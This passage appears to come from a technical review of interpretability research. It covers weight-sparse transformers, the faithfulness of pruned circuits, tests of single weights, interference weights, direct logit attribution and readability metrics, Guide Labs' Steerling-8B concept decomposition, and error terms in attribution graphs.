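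They also switched off the position-dependent heads and measured whether the model's attention still favoured a usable tool over a container. The standardised effect was −0.158 for late fusion and −0.298 for the standard model. The −0.672 in the paper's headline comparison comes from a third, more tightly constrained design. The smaller effect for late fusion is less reassuring than it looks, because that model's preference for the tool was tiny to begin with and mostly disappeared, falling from 0.0058 to 0.0008.

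Position and meaning are also less cleanly separated than the paper suggests. The head that best links pronouns to nouns is in layer 4, and it is the second most position-dependent head in the late-fusion model.

Late fusion seems to have moved position-dependent behaviour deeper into the model, but Kerce and Fox don't establish what the early heads do instead. Their test measures only attention from pronouns to nouns, so a head that always attends to the previous token, or joins the pieces of a word, could score close to zero and still be essential. The models are also tiny, with 13 to 22 million parameters, and late fusion raised the validation loss from 1.81 to 1.91.

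The shift lends some support to the general idea behind Oskin's hypothesis, since changing one part of a transformer can move a job to a different depth. So an early layer in a redesigned model may be quiet because the job now happens elsewhere.

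## What stays mixed when most weights are zero

In Oskin's models, each set-operation unit has a named operation, but its operands can draw on every coordinate of the stream. Weight-sparse transformers instead use conventional units, but most of the weights between them are zero, so each unit reads from and writes to only a few places. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, introduced the design in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A circuit is the part of a model that performs one task. The circuits in these models are often small enough to follow by hand, but some of their units still have several functions.

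### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have 8 layers and a stream of 2,048 channels, and their training data is Python code. Training differs from the usual procedure in three ways:

1. After each update, it keeps only the largest weights in every matrix, ignoring sign, and sets the rest to zero. A weight can return if a later update makes it large enough.
2. The number of weights it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training, so the model starts dense and becomes sparse.
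3. Every neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to go permanently silent.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later tested a model weight by weight. About 99 percent of that model's weights are zero.

Limiting a model to a small number of nonzero weights should discourage superposition, because spreading a feature over several neurons uses more of those weights. Suppose a feature depends on four inputs, and three later units use it. If the feature has its own neuron, it needs 4 + 3 = 7 weights. If it is spread over five neurons, each connected to the same inputs and later units, it needs 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves fewer for everything else.

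Sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it ordinarily lacks. Rotating the stream would turn a few nonzero weights into many, so the model can no longer use every rotation equally well. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single channel of the stream means.

Forcing most weights to zero discourages spreading one feature over many units, but it only indirectly discourages giving one unit several features. A neuron with four inputs can still use two for one concept and two for another. If the concepts rarely occur together, sharing the neuron may save weights.

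### Cutting out the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, most of them a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task:

1. They counted as a node every neuron, every query, key and value channel, and every channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the stream.
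2. They gave each node a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its mean over the training text, which is called mean ablation.
3. They trained the switches to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node left on.
4. They kept just enough nodes to reach a fixed target loss.

Mean ablation keeps a node's constant contribution but removes everything that depends on the text. The reverse check, ablating only the circuit's nodes in the full model, ruined the model's performance on the task.

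### Two heads that track a variable

In one task, a program sets a variable called "current" to either an empty set or an empty string. Later, the model has to continue "current" with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. The token that creates the set says nothing about which variable it belongs to, so the model has to connect the two. Gao and colleagues believe that it does so with two attention heads:

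- In layer 4, a head attends to recent tokens and copies the name "current" onto the token that creates the set or string. It uses a single value channel for this.
- In layer 6, when "current" appears again, another head uses the name as both query and key. It therefore attends to the token that now carries the name, and copies the type from there.

The circuit uses four query and key channels and three value channels, with 100 edges (nonzero weights) connecting them to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues present it as only partly disentangled, so a clear account of the algorithm doesn't mean that every channel has only one meaning.

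A second circuit decides whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two. The size of the value in one channel of the stream represents the nesting depth, and the model computes it by averaging over the preceding text. This suggests that a long list could fool the model. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but 0.05 over 40, the same as one bracket over 20. As predicted, the full, unpruned model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and so did dense models of similar ability.

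The simple description of the bracket circuit covers 6 channels and 283 edges. It omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last layer, which have 1,217 edges between them. To leave these out, Gao and colleagues had to rescale some of the remaining activations. They justified this by showing that layer 3 mostly amplifies the signal from layer 2. Removing layer 3's contribution to the depth channel raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.004 nats, but replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution raised it by only 0.0007 nats. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

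They also tested a query channel in the quotation-mark circuit that looked constant. Fixing it at one value on ordinary text raised the loss by only 0.000026 nats per token. Oskin's constant value channels still need a similar test. A constant query differs from a constant value, though, because the keys still vary, so the head can still attend to different tokens.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

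Circuits were substantially smaller in sparse models than in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits further but worsens the predictions. A larger model improves this trade-off, so it can be more capable for a given circuit size.

Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping their circuits interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their November 2026 survey. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, because graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers and handle scattered zeros inefficiently.

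Making an existing model sparse would take much less compute than training a sparse one from scratch, but deleting small weights doesn't seem to be enough to simplify its circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained vision transformer gave it circuits with fewer weights but more nodes on average. The benefit of sparsity may therefore come from learning under the constraint rather than from the zeros themselves.

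Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead approximate each matrix of a trained model as the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each coordinate between $A$ and $B$ becomes a unit with few inputs and outputs. At the same fidelity to the original model, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those of rival methods, and fitting them took less than 1 percent as much data. However, a unit with few connections can still be polysemantic.

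In a third approach, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps ("bridges") between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and carried the change through a bridge to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

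### Units that still have several jobs

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many circuits, especially for harder tasks, include units that are not monosemantic. Concepts are often spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition within groups of a few nodes may be useful, or that the models may be too narrow. The models' layers have thousands of units, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of features. If width is the problem, the mixing should fade as models get wider with the same number of nonzero weights.

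Some channels seem to have one meaning on all kinds of training text. One is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it is unusually clean.

A unit can also be understandable without being simply on or off. One node in the bracket circuit has three levels, one each for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Some key channels grow steadily through the text, which makes heads attend more to recent tokens. Oskin's readability score would probably count either kind of unit as fuzzy if its values were bounded.

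To see how much these intermediate values matter, Gao and colleagues replaced each node in a circuit with a two-valued step. Many circuits still worked, but the results were noisy. Surprisingly, the replacement generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, even though models with fewer had smaller circuits. The goals of small circuits and clean on–off units may therefore partly conflict.

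### Circuits that the model may not use

A pruned circuit can perform a task differently from the full model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two did.

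Drori then tested whether the circuits matched what the models were doing. The first test used a nonsense task, in which a sentence with a male name has to end in "is" and one with a female name in "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 percent accuracy, although no model would have learned such a rule. The sensible version, which ends in "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The extra nodes needed for the nonsense task are somewhat reassuring, but there are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, so a search can find many circuits for behavior the model never learned.

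Other tests compared the same components before and after pruning. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit for "he" or "she", the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were almost inactive except on names. In another circuit, a node that detected questions after pruning did not detect them in the full model.

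The most convincing test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the correct pronoun matches the first name. In the pruning data the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model didn't rely on this shortcut, since it was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. Many of them were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences, so they used the shortcut instead of the model's own method.

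Normalisation may be part of the problem. With most nodes switched off, the residual stream vector is shorter, and the final normalisation step scales up what remains, so a few weak contributions can determine the prediction. Fixing the scale at its full-model value made the circuits much larger, but they generalised better in only one of the two models Drori compared.

Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. Mean ablation would also have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". As Drori points out, the results therefore cast doubt on the pruning method more than on sparse training. They also don't show that the published circuits are wrong. The bracket circuit correctly predicted an error of the unpruned model, which is independent evidence for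 it.

One respondent, apparently a member of the original team, praised the evidence that nodes change roles but reported that mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments. Another, a researcher on parameter decomposition, described similar problems. With enough nodes to switch off, a search can choose ones whose effects cancel out. The researcher suggested letting an adversary switch some of the discarded nodes back on, much as Braun and colleagues search for damaging combinations. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits don't fully meet a stricter standard, under which an irrelevant node should be able to take any value it has on ordinary text, not only its mean.

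A model may have more than one faithful circuit for the same task. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models on short logic proofs. The circuits of a dense model and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero shared few of their connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The ten most important attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but only when a fixed rule chose among heads with equal scores. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, this overlap fell sharply.

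### Describing one weight on all kinds of text

A task circuit shows what a unit does on one task, and the same unit could do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this problem by asking when a single weight matters across the whole training distribution. They test each weight as follows:

1. They set the weight to zero and record how much the model's predictions change at every position in a large sample of text.
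2. They give a language model the contexts where the predictions changed most. It writes up to 100 short rules in Python that try to describe them, such as "the current token is a digit".
3. For each rule, they switch the weight back on only where the rule holds, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.
4. They also switch it on only where the rule does *not* hold. Little should return in this case.

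The recovered share in step 3 is

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

where $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss with the weight on only where the rule holds. The share in step 4, called the inverse, has the same form. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. With the weight on only at digits, the loss is 0.0001 above normal, so recovery is 0.9. With the weight on everywhere else, it is 0.0008 above normal, so the inverse is 0.2.

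The score, 0.8 here, is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds on no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes rules that are always true, which would recover everything without describing anything.

With 100 attempts per weight, some rules will fit the sample by luck. The researchers therefore tested the best rule on new text, first on one slice and then on ten others. The strictest figure counts a weight only if its average over the ten slices passes reliably:

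| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled from feed-forward layers, so they exclude attention layers. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which doesn't match any column. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gave 17 to 35 percent, which fits the test on one new slice. The last column is the safest to use.

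The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison, since code may be easier to describe with rules about tokens. In those models, sparse training raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable description from 1.5 to 9.6 percent, which leaves about nine in ten without one. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most parameters in these models are interpretable if one includes the zeros, but in a model with 99 percent zeros that would be true even if nobody understood any of the nonzero weights.

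The shares also depend on what the rules can express. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 with rules limited to the current token and 0.83 with rules that could look back up to eight tokens. Rules of this kind cannot easily describe a weight that matters when a phrase refers to a person. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

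A neuron's individual weights can reveal structure that its label leaves out. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 most influential input weights, six matter mainly on these verbs, three lower the neuron's activation on verbs of thought like "believed", and seven matter on commas and full stops. Most of these weights fit a single function, since a good detector for speech has to reject similar verbs. Different inputs suggest polysemanticity only if they are unrelated.

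### Connections that exist because features overlap

Even if researchers had a perfect list of monosemantic features, the weights between them could be misleading. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. A unit that reads feature 1 is therefore also connected to features 2 and 3 with a weight of −0.5, even if neither connection is useful. Such a connection is called an interference weight.

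In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They define an interference weight as a connection between interpretable components, through the narrow stream, that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To find these weights, they first replaced the neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get 331 million "virtual weights", the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output logits.

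The model can't independently set every connection from a current token to a next one. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million such connections. All of them pass through a stream of 256 channels, and the two matrices involved contain only about 2.1 million numbers.

To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

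Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each connection. Its *helpfulness* is how much the average loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful connection has a negative value. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a connection that adds an amount $a$ to the logit of a token with probability $p$, this is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\,a^2\,\big]$$

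A connection that adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. One that adds only 1, but to a token with a probability of 0.5, has an effectiveness of 0.125, almost 300 times higher. The model can therefore tolerate the connection from "IN" to "utions", because other components push "utions" down so far that the connection hardly ever matters.

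Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so a large weight is not a reliable sign of a real circuit. Effectiveness was a better guide, because the most effective connections in each group were nearly all helpful, and no harmful one was close to as effective as the best of them. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, the total harm was about 8 percent of the total help. Interference therefore seems to be a bigger problem for people reading the weights than for the model.

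Removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. But almost half of the sampled connections helped at least slightly. Keeping 90 percent of the total help would take an estimated 2.4 percent of the connections, or about 8 million, which is still nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference isn't enough to make the model look sparse, and that it may need a better set of features. Several of their transcoder features are polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably are too. Some of the apparent density could come from these mixed units.

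In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that the big advantage of weight-sparse training is guaranteeing no interference weights, though at a "terrible cost" in training. The guarantee applies if each neuron or channel is itself a feature, but Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that are also used for other things. If one concept uses nodes 1 and 2 and another uses nodes 2 and 3, anything that reads the second concept is also connected to the first through node 2. Concepts can then interfere with each other even though every individual weight was worth keeping. Measuring how helpful the connections between concepts are in a weight-sparse model would show how often this happens.

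## How much of a prediction the readable parts account for

A readable unit helps explain a prediction only if the model relies on it. Researchers measure this reliance in several ways, which can give very different scores for the same model. The most direct way is to split a single prediction into the amounts that each component added.

### Splitting one score into contributions

Direct logit attribution works because everything that components write to the stream adds up. To explain why a model predicted token $y$, a researcher does the following:

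1. Run the model on the prompt and record the vector $o_c$ that each component $c$ writes at the last position.
2. Apply the final normalisation to these vectors with the scale it had in that run, which keeps the sum linear.
3. Take the dot product of each vector with $w_y$, the row of the unembedding for $y$.

$$a_c = w_y \cdot o_c, \qquad \text{logit}_y = \sum_c a_c$$

The sum is exact, but it covers only direct effects. Suppose an early head moves information about "best" to the last position, and a late unit reads it and promotes "worst". The sum attributes that promotion entirely to the unit, although the unit could not have produced it without the head.

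A component can also get credit without affecting the prediction. Adding 2 to the logit of every token leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it counts as a contribution of +2 to "worst". Comparing the logit of "worst" with that of a rival such as "best" would avoid this.

Contributions can be negative, so turning them into a share requires another choice. Take some invented numbers. Readable components contribute +9 and −3 to a logit, and unreadable ones contribute +6 and −4. The logit is 8, and the readable share could be any of these:

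| Method | Calculation | Readable share |
|---|---|---|
| Net contributions | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Positive contributions only | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Sizes, ignoring signs | 12 of 22 | 55% |

### "Worst" after "It was the best of times"

In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin applied direct logit attribution to a model with Boolean heads and set operations in its feed-forward layers, trained with the crispness penalty alone. The model gives "worst" a probability of 0.83 after "It was the best of times, it was the". He reports that about three-quarters of the attribution comes from attention heads and named feed-forward units, and the rest from GELU units. He doesn't specify how he treated negative contributions.

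The named units clearly matter, since one of them contributes +2.14 and no single head contributes more than 0.77. The token "worst" ranks 9th among the tokens that the superlative unit in layer 11 promotes. It ranks 39th for a unit in layer 8 that promotes "not", "instead" and "less".

The model adds the two units' contributions, whereas Oskin describes the result as the intersection of a superlative and a negation. Suppose the first unit adds 3 to the score for "best" and 2 to the score for "worst", while the second adds nothing to "best" and 1.5 to "worst". Then "worst" wins by 3.5 to 3 without any unit having computed "superlative and negative".

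A unit counts as named here if its operation is known, even if its operands are not. The two large contributors that rank the token "worst" below 1,000th place raise its logit, but they may do little to lift it above other tokens.

Counting every attention head as readable inflates the figure further. Most value channels in these models are constant, so they add nearly the same vector whatever the text is, and that vector may happen to raise the logit of "worst". If 20 such channels each raised it by 0.05, they would add 1.0 to the attribution counted as readable, but they would also raise the logit of "worst" by nearly the same amount after "The capital of France is".

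How much this matters depends on the heads' total contribution, since each contributes little but there are 144 of them. If heads supplied 20 of the 75 percentage points, and only a third of that came through selective channels, the readable share would fall to about 62 percent. (These numbers are invented too.) At least one head, in layer 9, seems to have a readable role. It responds to words like "perfect", "love" and "review", and contributes +0.67. The words it mainly promotes concern approval or rejection, so it probably detects that the prompt evaluates something.

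### "Than" after "The cat is much bigger"

Even a fully readable attribution is of little use if it has a thousand parts. Researchers therefore also estimate the effective number of contributors. They first turn the contributions into shares, $p_c = |a_c| / \sum_k |a_k|$, and then usually apply one of two formulas:

$$N_1 = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2} \qquad\qquad N_2 = \exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\Big)$$

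$N_1$ and $N_2$ are both 10 if ten components contribute equally. They can differ a lot when the contributions are unequal. If one component contributes half of the total and 50 others contribute 1 percent each, $N_1$ is about 4 and $N_2$ is about 14.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin compared three models on the prompt "The cat is much bigger", which all of them continue with "than":

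| Model | Effective contributors | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GELU model | about 1,200 | many small ones |
| Learned blend | about 31 | a head that reads "bigger" (+3.0) |
| Learned blend with the strongest decorrelation penalty | about 15 | a unit for "longer" and "more" (+2.9), a head that reads "bigger" (+2.9), a unit for "more", "less" and "weaker" (+1.9) |

The last model predicts "than" because two units detect a comparative and a head reads the word "bigger". The same three components also promote "than" in other comparative sentences, such as one describing results as "more significant".

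Oskin doesn't give his formula, and the middle row suggests that the choice of formula matters. He writes that one head accounts for most of the prediction in that model. If its share $p_c$ were above one half, $N_1$ would be below 4, far from 31. So either he used a formula closer to $N_2$, or "most" refers to the net total after positive and negative contributions cancel.

Even with the same formula for all three models, the gap between 1,200 and 31 is too large to dismiss. Most of the concentration was there before the decorrelation penalty, which only reduced the count from 31 to 15. The penalty's more interesting effect is to change which components contribute most. Without it, no feed-forward unit for comparatives is among the largest contributors.

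A prediction with a low count can still be unreadable, though. If a single opaque head produced the whole prediction, the count would be 1. Parts can also be labeled when the count is high. Oskin could label neurons in the GELU model by the tokens that activate them, and some clearly responded to comparatives. He concludes that the bounded design concentrates a prediction in fewer parts but doesn't provide labels for them.

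The count also depends on what is treated as a component. An attention head counts as one component, although it moves 64 numbers. All three models have the same number of heads, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect. However, a prediction that runs through one head will look more concentrated than the same prediction spread over separate units.

### Why attention-driven predictions stay diffuse

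The short list for "than" is unusual. When the model predicts "be" after "They will never", the attribution spreads over hundreds of components, and Oskin finds no short list of named ones. He reports the same for other predictions that depend mainly on attention. When the model continues the sentence about the cat, the attribution is also diffuse for most function words and punctuation marks.

The attention patterns are still easy to plot in these cases, even though no small group of components accounts for the score. Later in the same sentence, for example, a head in layer 9 attends to the earlier "cat" and helps the model predict "cat" again.

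Oskin doesn't test why these attributions are diffuse. One likely cause is the attribution method. Heads often supply information that later units turn into a prediction. Direct logit attribution credits those later units, and if many of them use the information, the credit is split among them. The experiments on ordinary transformers showed that heads also share work, so even attention's direct contribution may be spread across many heads.

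The choice of words could also matter. "Than" nearly always follows a comparative, so a few detectors are enough to predict it. "Be" fits so many contexts that many components probably raise it slightly, perhaps including constant channels. This explanation does not involve attention itself, and one could test it separately by comparing predictions of rare and common words that depend equally on attention.

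### The share of output carried by readable units

Direct logit attribution explains one token at a time. To get a figure for a whole model, Oskin weights each feed-forward unit by the length of its output column, $\lVert c_u \rVert$. He reports that, with this weighting, crisp operators account for 87 percent of the "load-bearing computation" in the model with the learned blend.

He trained four versions of that model with different penalties on GELU's share of each unit, $1-\alpha_u$:

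| Penalty on the GELU share | Mean α | Units with α above 0.9 | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0% | 51% |
| 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.2% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 9.2% | 61% |
| 0.01, rising to 0.1 | 0.81 | 19.7% | 87% |

The first row shows that the weighted share can't be the part that belongs to units with $\alpha$ above 0.9, because there are none and the share is still 51 percent. The most natural reading is a weighted average of $\alpha$:

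$$\frac{\sum_u \alpha_u \lVert c_u \rVert}{\sum_u \lVert c_u \rVert}$$

If so, a layer in which every unit had an $\alpha$ of 0.87 would score 87 percent without containing one nearly pure set operation.

The length of a column is also a poor measure of how much a unit writes, because a unit with a long column may almost never be active. The value of $\alpha$ can overstate the set operation's share of the output, since a set operation can't exceed 1 while GELU has no upper limit. Suppose a unit has an $\alpha$ of 0.87, its set operation gives 0.5, and its GELU gives 4. The set operation then supplies $0.87 \times 0.5 = 0.435$ and GELU supplies $0.13 \times 4 = 0.52$. The unit counts as 87 percent readable, but more than half of its output comes from GELU.

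Training also directly favors a higher value of this measure, because the penalty is proportional to $(1-\alpha_u)\lVert c_u \rVert$, the quantity the formula treats as unreadable. The rise to 87 percent therefore shows that the penalty worked, but it is weaker evidence that the model came to depend on its set operations. Measuring the two parts of each unit's output on real text would be more informative.

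### The share of loss recovered

None of these measures tests whether an explanation is good enough to replace the component it describes. To test that, researchers use the same kind of recovery score that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied to single weights. With $L_{\text{expl}}$ for the loss when the explanation supplies the component's output, and $L_0$ and $L_{\text{off}}$ again for the losses with and without the component, the share recovered is

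$$\frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{expl}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

Here are three cases with invented round numbers and a normal loss of 3.0 nats:

| Component switched off by | Loss when off | Loss with the explanation | Recovered | Extra loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| setting it to zero | 5.0 | 3.2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| fixing it at its mean | 3.5 | 3.2 | 60% | 0.2 |
| fixing a less important component at its mean | 3.02 | 3.01 | 50% | 0.01 |

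The first two rows describe the same explanation of the same component. The percentage is much higher in the first row because setting the component to zero does more damage, which makes the denominator larger. In both cases the model's perplexity is about 24.5 instead of 20.1. The explanation in the third row has the lowest percentage but leaves almost nothing out, so the extra loss in nats should appear beside each percentage.

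The average can also hide rare failures. If an explanation adds 5 nats of loss on one token in a thousand and none on the rest, the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats. If the gap is 2 nats, the explanation still recovers 99.75 percent of it.

A replacement can work well without being readable. Oskin needed about 256 directions to restore the effect of the intersection units in layers 9 and 10, and most of those directions have no description. Replacing one component at a time can also be misleading, because later layers still receive normal input from the other components. If explanations replaced all 12 layers at once, each would receive input containing the errors of the earlier ones.

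For Oskin's models, the closest result is that removing every intersection unit raises the loss by 0.65 nats, but this figure can't be converted into a share of the prediction. A direct test would fix the GELU contributions and the unselective value channels at their means and measure how much worse the model predicts.

### Figures with different denominators

It is tempting to put Oskin's percentages together into one estimate of how much of a model is readable. They come from two models and measure different things:

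| Figure | Model | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| About three-quarters | Boolean heads, fixed share of GELU units, crispness penalty alone | the attribution of "worst" on one prompt |
| 87% | Learned blend | the total length of the feed-forward output columns |
| 39 to 65% | Learned blend | the number of feed-forward units, counting those with a nameable output |

Of the three figures, only the first includes attention. It also depends on the prompt, whereas the column lengths are the same for every text.

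Even the two figures from the same model, 87 and 65 percent, can't be multiplied to get the share of the output that is both crisp and nameable. Suppose one of ten units has an output column of length 91 and the other nine have columns of length 1. If only the nine short ones have names, 90 percent of the units are nameable, but they account for 9 percent of the total length. To combine the figures, one would have to know which units are both crisp and nameable, and weight the units the same way for both figures.

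The comparison of 15 with 1,200 contributors comes from yet another version of the model, and both figures are counts, not shares of a prediction.

### A concept model that reports a remainder

The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model described in its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model's last step splits every prediction into labeled concepts, unlabeled concepts and whatever is left. A separate system first tagged chunks of the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "sports" or "formal tone". The model learned to detect these concepts during training, and it also learned a set of about 100,000 unlabeled ones.

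Each concept has a vector. For every token, the model multiplies each vector by an activation between 0 and 1. It adds up the labeled concepts to get $\hat{k}$ and the unlabeled ones to get $\hat{u}$. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the difference between their sum and the transformer's final vector $h$:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{logit}_y = w_y \cdot \hat{k} + w_y \cdot \hat{u} + w_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

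This is direct logit attribution with the final vector split into concepts instead of components. In the finished model, at most 32 labeled and 128 unlabeled concepts are active per token, so each prediction is divided among at most 160 concepts and a residual.

Guide Labs measures the share that runs through concepts as

$$\frac{|w_y \cdot \hat{k}| + |w_y \cdot \hat{u}|}{|w_y \cdot \hat{k}| + |w_y \cdot \hat{u}| + |w_y \cdot \varepsilon|}$$

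On new text, the readable parts account for an average of 87.6 percent of a prediction, and the residual accounts for the other 12.4 percent. An earlier announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gave the readable share as over 84 percent. The company had extrapolated from smaller models and expected 91.9 percent, so the residual was about one and a half times as large as predicted.

The formula counts unlabeled concepts as explained, so the share of a prediction that lies outside the *named* concepts must be higher than 12.4 percent. If the named concepts, unlabeled concepts and residual had sizes of 2, 6.8 and 1.2, the score would be 88 percent, but the named concepts would supply only 20 percent. The score can also mislead because it uses absolute values. If the three terms were +5, −5 and +1, the score would be 91 percent, although the two concept terms cancel out and the whole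 logit equals the residual.

In tests on models with about a billion parameters, the score depended on how much capacity the model had for unlabeled concepts. It was about 90 percent when each unlabeled concept had its own unrestricted vector and about 80 percent with a more compact encoding. The models performed equally well in both cases, and their labeled concepts matched their labels equally well, so the extra 10 points did not come from a better understanding of the model.

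A model with no residual scores 100 percent by construction. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design of this kind, which passes only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$ to the output, so every prediction has to go through concepts. In later billion-parameter tests, Guide Labs found that a model trained without the residual predicted text much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible way to continue a passage, it scored about 0.31, compared with 0.36 with the residual.

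The company therefore kept the residual. But $\hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$ always equals $h$, so the concepts no longer limit what can reach the output. Training only discourages the model from using the residual, mainly by dropping parts of it at random.

The February announcement is more encouraging. When Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly. This is compatible with the smaller experiment because the finished model had a residual throughout training and had learned to work without parts of it. The benchmarks are also less sensitive to the removal if they mostly require the model to rank a few possible answers. The rise in loss on ordinary text would show more clearly how much the model's predictions depend on the residual.

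The labels are fairly good but not exact. The model detects labeled concepts in new text with a score of 0.962, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model rated how well the words each concept promotes fit its label, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs also acknowledges that a concept can carry information its label doesn't mention. For example, a "sports" concept might include information about gender, which would be another form of polysemanticity. The concept's contribution to the logit would still be exact, but its label would be incomplete.

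One of the company's examples suggests that many concepts can each contribute a small amount. When asked about putting all one's savings into a single stock, the model wrote a passage whose top two concepts were "Risk and Danger", with a score of 0.017, and "Investing and Capital Markets", with 0.011. If these scores are shares of the total, the five largest add up to only about 5 percent.

The explanation's biggest limit is that it splits the final vector into concepts but doesn't explain how the transformer computed that vector. The 87.6 percent is therefore a share of the last step only, whereas Oskin's attribution at least extends back to individual heads and units in every layer. The concept layer has about 4 percent of the model's parameters, and the company says it does not claim to make the whole model understandable.

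### Error terms in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace a prediction all the way back to the input. For a single prompt, the method works roughly like this:

1. Transcoders, trained beforehand, describe the output of the feed-forward layers as a sum of sparse features.
2. At every layer and position, the researchers record the difference between this sum and the real output. The difference becomes an error term.
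3. They hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the original run. The effect of one feature on the input to another is then linear, so they can calculate it exactly.
4. They keep the features and connections that contribute most to the prediction.

Before this last step, the graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly, because the error terms add back whatever the features miss. But an error term has no label, and the graph doesn't show what caused it, so any influence that passes through one can't be traced further back.

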